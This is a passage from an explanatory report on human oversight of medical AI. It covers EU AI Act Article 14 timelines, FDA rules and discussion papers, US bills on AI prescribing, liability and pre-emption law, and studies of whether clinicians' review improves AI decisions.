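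Article 14 concerns the people whom the hospital or clinic puts in charge, and it gives patients no right to use the controls themselves. This gap is clearest at home, because the Act places these duties on a "deployer", a term that excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional purpose. A woman who wears an insulin pump is therefore not its overseer in law, although she may be the only person who could stop it overnight. Her diabetes clinic might count as the deployer, but it usually sees her data weeks later.

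The maker also has duties that affect every patient using a system. If it has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate", and to tell the organisations that use it. The words "as appropriate" let the maker of a faulty insulin pump choose a safer remedy than disabling every pump at once.

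### Where do the European rules stand in December 2026?

The AI Act became law in 2024, but its rules take effect on different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national systems for assessing products were late. Parliament had approved the regulation in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

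AI in medical devices now has to comply with Article 14 from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned. For separately listed uses, such as emergency patient triage, the date is December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives both dates and notes that the regulation clarifies a grace period for existing systems. A system already on the market when the rules start generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Some patients may therefore still use devices exempt from Article 14 well after 2028.

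Medical devices nearly gained a much larger exemption. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where most of its requirements don't apply directly. The Commission would instead have had to take those requirements into account when writing detailed rules under medical device law. Some members of Parliament supported a similar change. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law wouldn't close the gap.

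Negotiators from Parliament and the member states rejected the move on May 7, 2026, as Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* explains. They agreed instead to give the Commission a narrower power to limit particular duties under the AI Act where device law already gives equal or better protection, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission must specify those limits by August 2, 2027.

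The Commission may limit makers' duty under Article 14 to design for human oversight, but hospitals would still have to appoint overseers under Article 26, which it can't limit. Whether it can justify relaxing Article 14 depends on what counts as equal protection. Makers can reasonably complain about duplication if they must document the same risks twice. It would be harder to show that a general duty to make a device safe and effective gives a doctor the same power to reverse its decision as Article 14 does.

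Parliament is now working on a separate reform of medical device law, which has not yet changed Article 14. Its public health committee adopted a position on December 3, 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, and asks the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documenting and supervising high-risk devices. The full Parliament should vote between December 14 and 17, after which it can negotiate with the member states.

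European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions, but it doesn't set standards for the controls on a medical device.

### When does the FDA rely on a professional instead?

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA doesn't regulate it. The agency revised its guidance on this exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. To be excluded, software must give its recommendations to a health professional and must not analyse medical images or signals from the body. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

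Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic for pneumonia and shows the doctor the guideline, the patient's allergies and the test results it used. The doctor can check whether the recommendation follows from them, and may notice if the program has missed a kidney problem. The exemption exists because the doctor's judgement protects the patient in place of an FDA review.

This reasoning doesn't apply when the doctor can't check the software or doesn't have time to. IDx-DR doesn't qualify because it analyses images, and neither does software that gives recommendations directly to patients. The FDA also treats urgent decisions differently, since a doctor treating a stroke may not have time to study the basis for a recommendation.

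In the January revision, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Earlier guidance generally called for a list of options. A single recommendation is quicker to use but may be easier to accept without thinking.

The exemption requires the software to make review possible, but the doctor could accept every recommendation without reviewing it and the program would still be exempt from FDA regulation. For products it does regulate, the agency can require human backup when it thinks the risk justifies it. For example, it required an anaesthesia professional to be on site for the sedation machine Sedasys, but authorised IDx-DR without requiring anyone to read the photographs.

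### The FDA's two scales for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper rates each function of a product on two scales, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains using the agency's examples.

One scale measures how independently the software acts. Software at the lowest level gives information that doesn't point to a particular action, such as a risk score for heart disease. Software at the second level directs someone to act, for example by advising them to go to an emergency department. Software at the third level acts under a clinician's supervision, and software at the highest level acts alone. The other scale measures how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

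Risk depends on both scales. Even when software only gives information, advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting background insulin ranks high. If software acted by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The table places three existing services on the scales. The placements are a judgement based on how each service works, not FDA ratings.

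| System | How independently it acts | Possible consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| UpDoc, which adjusts medication within limits a clinician sets | Acts under supervision | Severe for a drug such as insulin |
| Unpacked, which gives therapy by phone while clinicians receive alerts | Acts under supervision | Often limited, but severe if it misses a suicidal patient |
| Doctronic, if physicians stop approving renewals in advance | Acts alone | Limited for some drugs, severe for a blood thinner |

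Doctronic would rank lower on the first scale while a physician still approves every renewal. The rating therefore depends on how people use the software as well as what it does, so a company could raise its product's risk without changing any code.

The FDA's approach would also make it harder for companies to disguise how much their products direct patients. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make advice count as less directive if the patient would still probably act on it. Products for patients may get a higher rating for consequences because patients often can't recognise a wrong answer. Testers would examine whole conversations, since a chatbot that starts with general information may end up telling someone to change a dose.

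The paper suggests testing whether software that can carry out several steps by itself stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible. This test comes closer to requiring a human in the loop than Article 14 does. It would suit a prescribing system, which can wait for approval, much better than a closed-loop device that has to act within seconds.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Independent clinicians could review samples of the product's work, for instance, and the FDA asks whether other software could do some of the supervising. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly favours this approach because studies before launch are expensive and test only one version of a product. That criticism is fair, but monitoring finds some mistakes only after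 they have harmed patients, so it works best where errors are reversible and quickly noticed.

The proposals in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* are not policy. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't explain how the two scales relate to the FDA's existing risk classes or how much evidence each position would require. The law firm thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

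### Bills that would protect or replace the clinician

The Right to Override Act would protect clinicians who reject an AI system's output. That could help a nurse who might otherwise lose their job for overruling software that their hospital expects staff to follow. But the bill would not help patients when no clinician sees the decision, such as when software clears someone on its own.

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI prescribe drugs. An AI would count as the "practitioner licensed by law" whom federal law requires, provided that a state law authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. The bill doesn't require a human to supervise the prescriptions.

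The bill would remove one of the federal objections to Utah's pilot, but probably wouldn't by itself make the pilot lawful, because Doctronic's system apparently lacks FDA authorisation and relies on a temporary waiver of state rules. States could still refuse to allow any AI prescribers.

The Cicero Institute's model bill would go further by having states license AI services as providers. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among mostly conservative state legislators, has a related text. Iowa's House Study Bill 766 would have adopted this approach. Under such a system, the state would decide whether the company was fit to practise, much as it does for a doctor, instead of making a doctor answer for each decision.

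New York's Senate Bill 7263 takes nearly the opposite approach for chatbots. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that, if a person gave it, would amount to practising medicine or certain other professions without a licence. Telling users that they were talking to a machine wouldn't be a defence. The bill doesn't require a clinician to supervise the chatbot, but the threat of lawsuits would give companies a strong reason to involve one or to keep the chatbot from giving medical advice.

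| Proposal | Effect on human control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act | Protects clinicians who reject AI output | Proposed; not law |
| H.R. 238 | Lets AI prescribe where a state and the FDA allow it | Introduced in January 2025 and sent to a House committee; not law |
| Cicero Institute and ALEC models | License AI services as providers | No legal force unless a state adopts them |
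| Iowa HSB 766 | Would have licensed autonomous AI | Failed when the 2026 session ended |
| New York S7263 | Makes chatbot owners liable for unlicensed professional advice | Proposed in the 2025–26 session |

Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The two kinds of proposal don't strictly contradict each other. Congress could protect hospital doctors who overrule AI, and Iowa could still license a service that employs no doctors. Patients would then have quite different safeguards depending on where they went for care, and the cheaper service might well be the one where nobody can overrule the AI.

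Some states already require a human to make particular decisions. Illinois restricts therapy by AI, and California's Senate Bill 1120 requires that a licensed physician or other qualified professional make any decision by a health insurer to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The California law therefore entitles a patient to a human decision when an insurer refuses to cover a biopsy on those grounds, but not when a diagnostic program wrongly tells the patient that they don't need one.

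### Who answers for harm when no clinician reviewed the decision?

Suppose IDx-DR clears an American man who has serious retinopathy, and he loses much of his sight before his next test. He could sue the maker or the clinic, but he might well lose against both.

To win a lawsuit against the maker, he would usually have to show that the software was defective, that its warnings were inadequate or that the company was careless. A missed case doesn't prove any of these. The FDA authorised the system knowing that it missed some cases, so he may be one of the expected misses. Courts also disagree about whether software is a "product", which affects whether the strict rules on defective products apply.

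His case would be stronger if the maker had given poor warnings. Makers of prescription drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is supposed to tell the patient what matters. That rule makes little sense if no doctor exercises judgement over the decision, so a court might expect the maker to warn patients directly.

The clinic could be liable for its own mistakes, such as relying on the test despite the patient's blurred vision, failing to refer him after the software rejected his photographs, or carelessly choosing a system that had never worked well on patients like its own. But if it chose a properly tested system and followed the instructions, it may have done nothing wrong.

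If an autonomous system renewed a blood thinner for someone who had started bleeding, the label might name a physician who had never seen the case, and the patient could sue that physician too. The patient could argue that the physician accepted responsibility by allowing their name on the prescription. The physician would probably reply that they had no relationship with the patient and made no decision. Utah's agreement leaves it to the courts to decide whether the physician is liable.

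Nobody may therefore have to compensate the patient, even when everyone agrees that the software made a mistake. The same can happen when a doctor misses a disease without being negligent, but the doctor's patient can at least ask whether a competent colleague would have noticed the problem. It isn't clear whether a court should compare software with an average doctor, a specialist or another program.

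The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for harm that comes directly from a system's failure or misdiagnosis, and carry insurance for it. This is sensible because the developer can measure and reduce the error rate, while a primary care doctor can do neither. But the policy isn't law, and insurance doesn't guarantee payment if the patient has to prove somebody was at fault.

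### Can federal approval block a lawsuit?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state claims against device makers. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a device that had received premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law if their claim would impose safety requirements on such a device that differ from or add to those the FDA set when approving it. Claims that the maker broke the FDA's requirements can still proceed.

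Implantable defibrillators and deep brain stimulators go through this review. If a patient claimed that a brain stimulator should have had a better emergency stop, and the FDA had approved the design without one, the maker could argue that the patient was asking a state court to add to the FDA's requirements. The claim would probably fail. Patients can therefore have the weakest legal position with the devices the FDA has examined most closely.

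Makers of automated insulin pumps usually have less protection. The FDA clears most of these pumps through a less demanding process that compares them with devices already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state claims over a pacemaker lead that had been through that process. IDx-DR went through a third process, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, where the law on pre-emption is less settled. A company whose software has had no FDA review can't use pre-emption as a defence.

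This kind of pre-emption protects makers and doesn't normally stop a patient from suing a clinic or doctor for careless treatment. But it could complicate state laws on human oversight. If a state required every approved device to have an extra override control, the maker might argue that only the FDA could require one. A law on when doctors must check results would be easier to defend, because states have traditionally regulated medical practice.

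In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, since that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether software is one. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless.

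The directive makes that proof easier to obtain. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the injured person presents a plausible case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the person shows that these are likely. The company can rebut the presumption. It remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls, and it can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

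Human oversight could also matter in these cases, because a court must presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, the lack of a working stop control could help a patient win. Until August 2028, patients will generally have to rely on other safety rules or otherwise show that the device was defective. If the Commission limits Article 14 for some devices, patients who use them could permanently lose part of this advantage.

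The directive doesn't automatically make an expected error a defect. If a program misses 3% of cancers, as its instructions state, a court would have to decide whether the public was entitled to expect something safer. The directive covers makers and other suppliers, such as importers, but not hospitals that use the products to provide care. Someone who thinks a hospital should have had a dermatologist check the result has to sue under national law and usually has to prove that the hospital was at fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025.

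## Should human override be mandatory?

A law mandating human override could require a clinician to check every AI decision before it takes effect, or require only that someone can overrule the system when they see a reason to. The first rule can make care worse, because reviewers miss errors and sometimes change decisions that were right. The second is much easier to defend, at least for treatments that leave enough time to intervene.

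### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose a system errs in a share e of its cases. A reviewer catches a share c of those errors but wrongly changes a share f of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. The table applies the formula to 10,000 decisions by a system that is wrong 2% of the time, with two reviewers who each catch half of its errors.

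| | Reviewer who wrongly changes 0.2% of correct decisions | Reviewer who wrongly changes 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 100 | 100 |
| New errors the reviewer adds | 20 | 294 |
| Errors after review | 120 | 394 |
| Error rate after review | About 1.2% | About 3.9% |

The second reviewer is as good as the first at spotting the system's mistakes but nearly doubles the error rate. The system makes 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so a reviewer has far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. With these figures, review reduces errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 1% of correct decisions.

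That limit gets stricter as the system improves. If the system erred in only 0.5% of cases, the limit would be about 0.25%. A reviewer who wrongly changed one correct decision in 200 would then make results worse, although the same reviewer would improve results with the first system. A mandate that makes sense for a new product could become harmful as the product improves, even if the reviewers performed just as well.

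The formula counts all errors equally, but they are rarely equally bad. In Greater Manchester, the dermatologists who checked DERM's planned discharges called in 80 patients, four of whom had cancer. By a simple count, the check prevented four errors and caused about 76. Most people would still want it, because missing a cancer can do far more harm than losing an afternoon to an unnecessary appointment. The simple count is more useful when wrongly overriding the AI is also dangerous, as when a doctor refuses to renew a blood thinner that the patient needs.

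### Experiments on people and AI up to 2023

The broadest evidence on whether a human improves an AI's decisions predates today's models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, much as a doctor who could override the AI would.

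On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one set of experiments, adding people to an AI lowered accuracy at one task and raised it at another. The AI alone was right 73% of the time at both. People identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, though they didn't test this.

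Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence level, made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging for laws that rely on overseers understanding a system's output. But results varied widely between experiments, and the participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors, so the averages can't predict how a particular medical system would perform. AI has also improved a great deal since 2023, so giving a human the final say probably now lowers accuracy in more medical tasks.

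### Doctors alone, AI alone and both

Many medical trials test whether AI helps clinicians by comparing those who have it with those who don't. O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, made this comparison for patients with complicated heart disease. Mandating human override assumes that doctors improve the AI's decisions, and testing that requires a third group in which the AI works alone.

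MASAI, the largest trial of AI in cancer screening, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. This is strong evidence for radiologists working with AI, but the trial had no group whose mammograms were read by AI alone, so it doesn't show what the radiologists added.

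Goh and colleagues compared doctors working alone, doctors using the language model GPT-4, and GPT-4 working alone. They gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, with or without access to the model. The doctors with access had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet access to it improved the doctors' scores little, if at all. They may have asked it poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, but as Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure why access helped so little.

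A better way of combining the clinician's and the AI's opinions may help. In a later trial with 70 clinicians, the software made its own diagnosis and pointed out where it differed from the clinician's. Clinicians using it scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI went first, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. But they didn't clearly score higher than the AI alone.

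AI can outperform doctors by a wide margin. The medical reference service epocrates summarises a case for letting AI work alone. Proponents cite 159 simulated consultations in which a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors. GPT-4 is several generations old, so today's models would probably do better than its 92% on cases like Goh's.

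These results weaken the case for giving a doctor the final say on every written case, but they don't yet justify removing the doctor. In Goh's cases, somebody had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a diagnosis. None of these trials compared real patients whom an AI treated alone with patients whose doctor could overrule it, the comparison a legislator would most want to see.

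### Do reviewers notice the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias makes it easy to overestimate one term in the formula, the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting how suspicious each image was, on a standard scale, but the experimenters had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

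| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is roughly the share of errors that each group would catch. If a system was wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer caught only 20% of its errors, review would reduce total errors only if the reviewer wrongly changed fewer than 0.4% of correct decisions. Sánchez cautions that nobody's health depended on these readings and that real products err much less often than 12 times in 40. It is unclear how a lower error rate would affect the results, since people may relax even more when errors are rare. RAPS compares the problem to a partly self-driving car that goes 100,000 kilometres without an accident, by which time the driver has stopped paying attention.

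An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study, ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This finding is especially relevant to reviewing discharges, because a benign result from DERM likewise gives the reviewer no warning. However, the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

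Training may not solve the problem. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of them, the model's advice contained serious errors in three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

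Wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert, so the bias isn't limited to advice from machines. A reviewer could avoid the influence by making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but that would take about as long as working without the AI.

### Does using AI erode clinical skill?

Someone who overrules a machine needs to be able to do the same task, and people may get worse at tasks they no longer do. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced doctors performing colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before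 and 22.4% of 648 after.

A fall of six points would matter to patients, but AI may not have caused it. The doctors weren't randomly assigned, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

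| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The trial followed the same doctors for longer than the Polish study did, but it doesn't settle the question. For experienced doctors, its results are still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

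Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry but not an established effect. It would also be slow to appear. Mandatory override might not prevent it, because approving a machine's findings isn't the same practice as making them. Hospitals that rely on human override could have reviewers do some of their work without AI and measure their performance. Sánchez proposes studying such audits as a safety indicator.

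### What is the human there to do?

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often add a human to fix a machine's weaknesses without saying what the human should do, and forget that the combination of human and machine has weaknesses of its own. They identify nine roles for the human. The table gives a medical example of each, but only the first example comes from their paper.

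| Role | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the system | Adjusting a risk estimate that assumes a Jehovah's Witness will accept a blood transfusion | Facts the system lacks |
| Keeping care going in a failure | Ventilating a patient by hand | Skill, and to be nearby |
| Giving reasons | Explaining why chemotherapy would serve the patient's goals | An understanding of the recommendation |
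| Respecting dignity | Hearing a patient's objection to a discharge | Time to listen |
| Taking responsibility | Signing a prescription | Real power over the decision |
| Showing that somebody has acted | Sitting on a review panel that changes nothing | Very little |
| Slowing the system down | Giving a second signature before an irreversible treatment | Power to delay |
| Preserving a job | Staying on to approve routine scans | A contract |
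| Linking the system to the patient | Photographing the retina and passing on the result | Training in both tasks |

A doctor who doesn't improve the accuracy of a program's decisions might still be the right person to explain them. A law that required only a signature would provide neither greater accuracy nor an explanation.

### Four reasons for a mandate

The first reason to require human override is that some cases are unusual. A program can't allow for a fact that nobody gave it, such as the patient's refusal of transfusions. It could refer unusual cases to a doctor, but only if it recognised them as unusual. *Healthcare workers warn*, from the AFT, an American union that represents teachers, nurses and doctors, describes a patient whose dementia had progressed further than anyone had realised. Michael Massey, a resident physician, discovered during a visit that the man had missed several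 appointments, and arranged closer follow-up.

That is a good argument for seeing a doctor in person but a weaker one for mandatory review, because a doctor approving a queue of AI decisions from another building wouldn't have met the man either. A reviewer needs to be able to examine or at least phone the patient to notice what the program couldn't detect.

Hal and Sal, the two cancer patients who wanted different things from the same treatment, needed someone to ask what they were living for. A reviewer who saw only their scans and test results would be no better able than the software to take their values into account. Where treatment depends on the patient's goals, a law requiring a conversation with the patient beforehand would do more good than one requiring approval afterwards.

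The third reason is accountability. Massey doubts that anyone would be held responsible for an autonomous system's mistakes, whereas a doctor can lose their licence. But a law can hold the developer or hospital responsible instead. A named clinician can still help a patient find out what happened, if the clinician knows what happened.

Finally, patients need someone to appeal to. Michigan once let software accuse people of unemployment fraud without human involvement. The software sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, then took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a person reviewed the accusations, 44% were still wrong. Human review helped a great deal, but the system was still unacceptable.

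The argument from appeal is the most persuasive of the four because it holds even if the AI is more accurate than a doctor. It also doesn't require anyone to check every case. A service could offer human review on request, which might add only about 9% to dermatologists' reading, according to the earlier calculation for DERM.

### Delay, cost and lost access

Waiting for approval can harm patients. Medical Economics cites a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with either a voice-based AI or a physician. The AI group reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for the physician group. But the trial compared the AI with ordinary care, not with an AI whose suggestions a doctor approved the same day. A doctor can also approve the dosing rules in advance, which keeps a human involved without delaying each change.

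Review also costs money, and in some places there is nobody to do it. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician, writes in the Los Angeles Times that many Americans are choosing "between AI and nothing" rather than between AI and a trusted family doctor. He sees patients who have run out of an essential drug, and others whose bladder infections have reached their kidneys because they weren't treated promptly. Zikry also works for a company that sells AI care, but the fact that untreated infections spread doesn't depend on the company's credibility.

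The health economist Alon Bergman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that if a doctor must supervise each decision, AI can make existing doctors more productive, but the number of doctors still limits how many patients get care.

The careful reviewer in the first table prevented 80 errors in 10,000 decisions. Suppose that requiring this reviewer made the service so much slower or more expensive that 500 of the 10,000 patients went without care. The mandate would then be worthwhile only if an average error did more than six times as much harm as going without care. An error with a blood thinner could be that harmful, but an error with a cold sore cream is unlikely to be.

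The nurses and doctors quoted by AFT reply that governments should hire more staff and fund rural hospitals, and that cheap software would give them an excuse not to. Massey expects fewer doctors to choose primary care if AI takes over the visits. They may be right about the long-term effect, but a patient who needs a drug this month can't wait for a new doctor to finish training. A state could exempt areas with a proven shortage for a few years at a time, and renew the exemptions only if it had also tried to recruit clinicians.

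### Review in name only

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and software suppliers shift the blame for harm to the algorithms' operators.

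Green wrote about government decisions, such as those on benefits and policing, where the reviewer may have little expertise. Medical reviewers sometimes do much better, as the dermatologists in Manchester did. But even experts can't detect every fault. The Epic Sepsis Model was a program that warned clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could dismiss each alert, but because they saw one patient at a time, they had no good way to tell how often the program failed overall.

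Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. A hospital could produce the evidence on oversight by adding known errors and known correct decisions to reviewers' work and counting how many of each they changed. These counts would supply both of the reviewer's figures in the formula. If the reviewers failed, the hospital could give them more time, change what they see or stop claiming that their review protects patients.

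### Who takes the blame?

A person with no real control can still be held responsible for a machine's mistake. Borrowing terms from earlier work, Crootof and colleagues call such a person a "liability sponge", or a "moral crumple zone" when the person absorbs blame to protect the technology and its makers. One of their examples is the American destroyer *John S. McCain*. Its confusing touchscreen system used tiny type to show which station was steering, so the crew lost track and the ship collided with another vessel. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the same system across its destroyers.

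Sánchez notes that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow wrong AI advice, and for ignoring the AI if they reject correct advice. The body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should take more account of how the whole human-in-the-loop setup works, because many of its failures are outside the human's control.

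Giving the reviewer real control would often be better than removing the reviewer. Crootof and colleagues suggest that it can be fair to hold a person responsible when they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Some clinicians lack that power. According to MeriTalk, Senator Ed Markey told a hearing about nurses who can't override software without permission from a supervisor three floors away, and about staff who face sanctions for disagreeing with an algorithm. His Right to Override Act would protect clinicians who overrule AI and require employers to train them to do it. Both rules are sensible whether or not the law also requires someone to check every decision.

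### Reviewing only uncertain cases

Alternatively, a clinician could review only the cases in which the system is unsure. In an invented example, the least certain tenth of the system's decisions contains 60% of its errors. The careless reviewer from the first table would then check 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, correct 60 errors and introduce about 26 new ones. The total number of errors would fall from 200 to 166, whereas it rose to 394 when the same reviewer checked every decision.

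This approach would still miss 80 errors, because nobody would review the decisions the system was confident about. A program may be wrong with high confidence about kinds of patients who were rare in its training data, such as people with dark skin, so clinics would need to send some groups to a human regardless of the program's confidence. There is also little direct evidence for dividing work this way. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled divided tasks between people and AI in advance. On average, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

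### Sampling

Checking a random sample of decisions, as Utah plans to do in the last phase of its prescription pilot, can show that a system is getting worse but misses most individual errors. If clinicians randomly checked 500 of the 10,000 decisions and caught half of the errors in them, they would find about five of the 200 errors. Finding ten would be a fairly clear sign that the system had got worse, since chance alone would produce ten or more only about 3% of the time.

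Sampling therefore suits treatments whose errors are mild or reversible, and those that act too fast for anyone to approve them first. It makes more sense for an antihistamine than for a blood thinner. The clinicians who review the sample also need patients' full records, not only the AI's summary.

### Licensing the system

Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* in April 2026 that the United States license autonomous AI somewhat as it licenses doctors. As Bergman described the plan to Penn LDI, a system would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the national medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does. After that, it could work within a defined scope and would have to refer anything outside it. The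 licence would last one or two years. A new federal office would oversee the scheme, and developers' fees would pay for it.

The exams are the least useful part. Today's best models would probably pass them easily, and a written exam doesn't measure whether patients get better. The licence should depend mainly on outcomes, such as dangerously low blood sugar for an insulin pump, or cancers later found in patients whom a program discharged. These outcomes take time to appear, and they need a fair comparison with ordinary care, because a company could otherwise improve its results by turning away the sickest people.

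Licensing would remove the need for anyone to approve each decision, which suits closed-loop devices. But it gives patients no remedy when they disagree with a decision, so the licence would need to require a human patients can reach.

### A second AI as supervisor

The American research agency ARPA-H is funding an ambitious attempt to have one AI supervise another. Its ADVOCATE programme would create AI agents that can book appointments, advise on diet and exercise, and write and change prescriptions for people with heart disease, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). The four-year programme has a budget of $62.7 million. ARPA-H has chosen three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc, to build agents that care for people with heart failure between visits and refer them to clinicians when necessary. The companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of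 getting their contracts.

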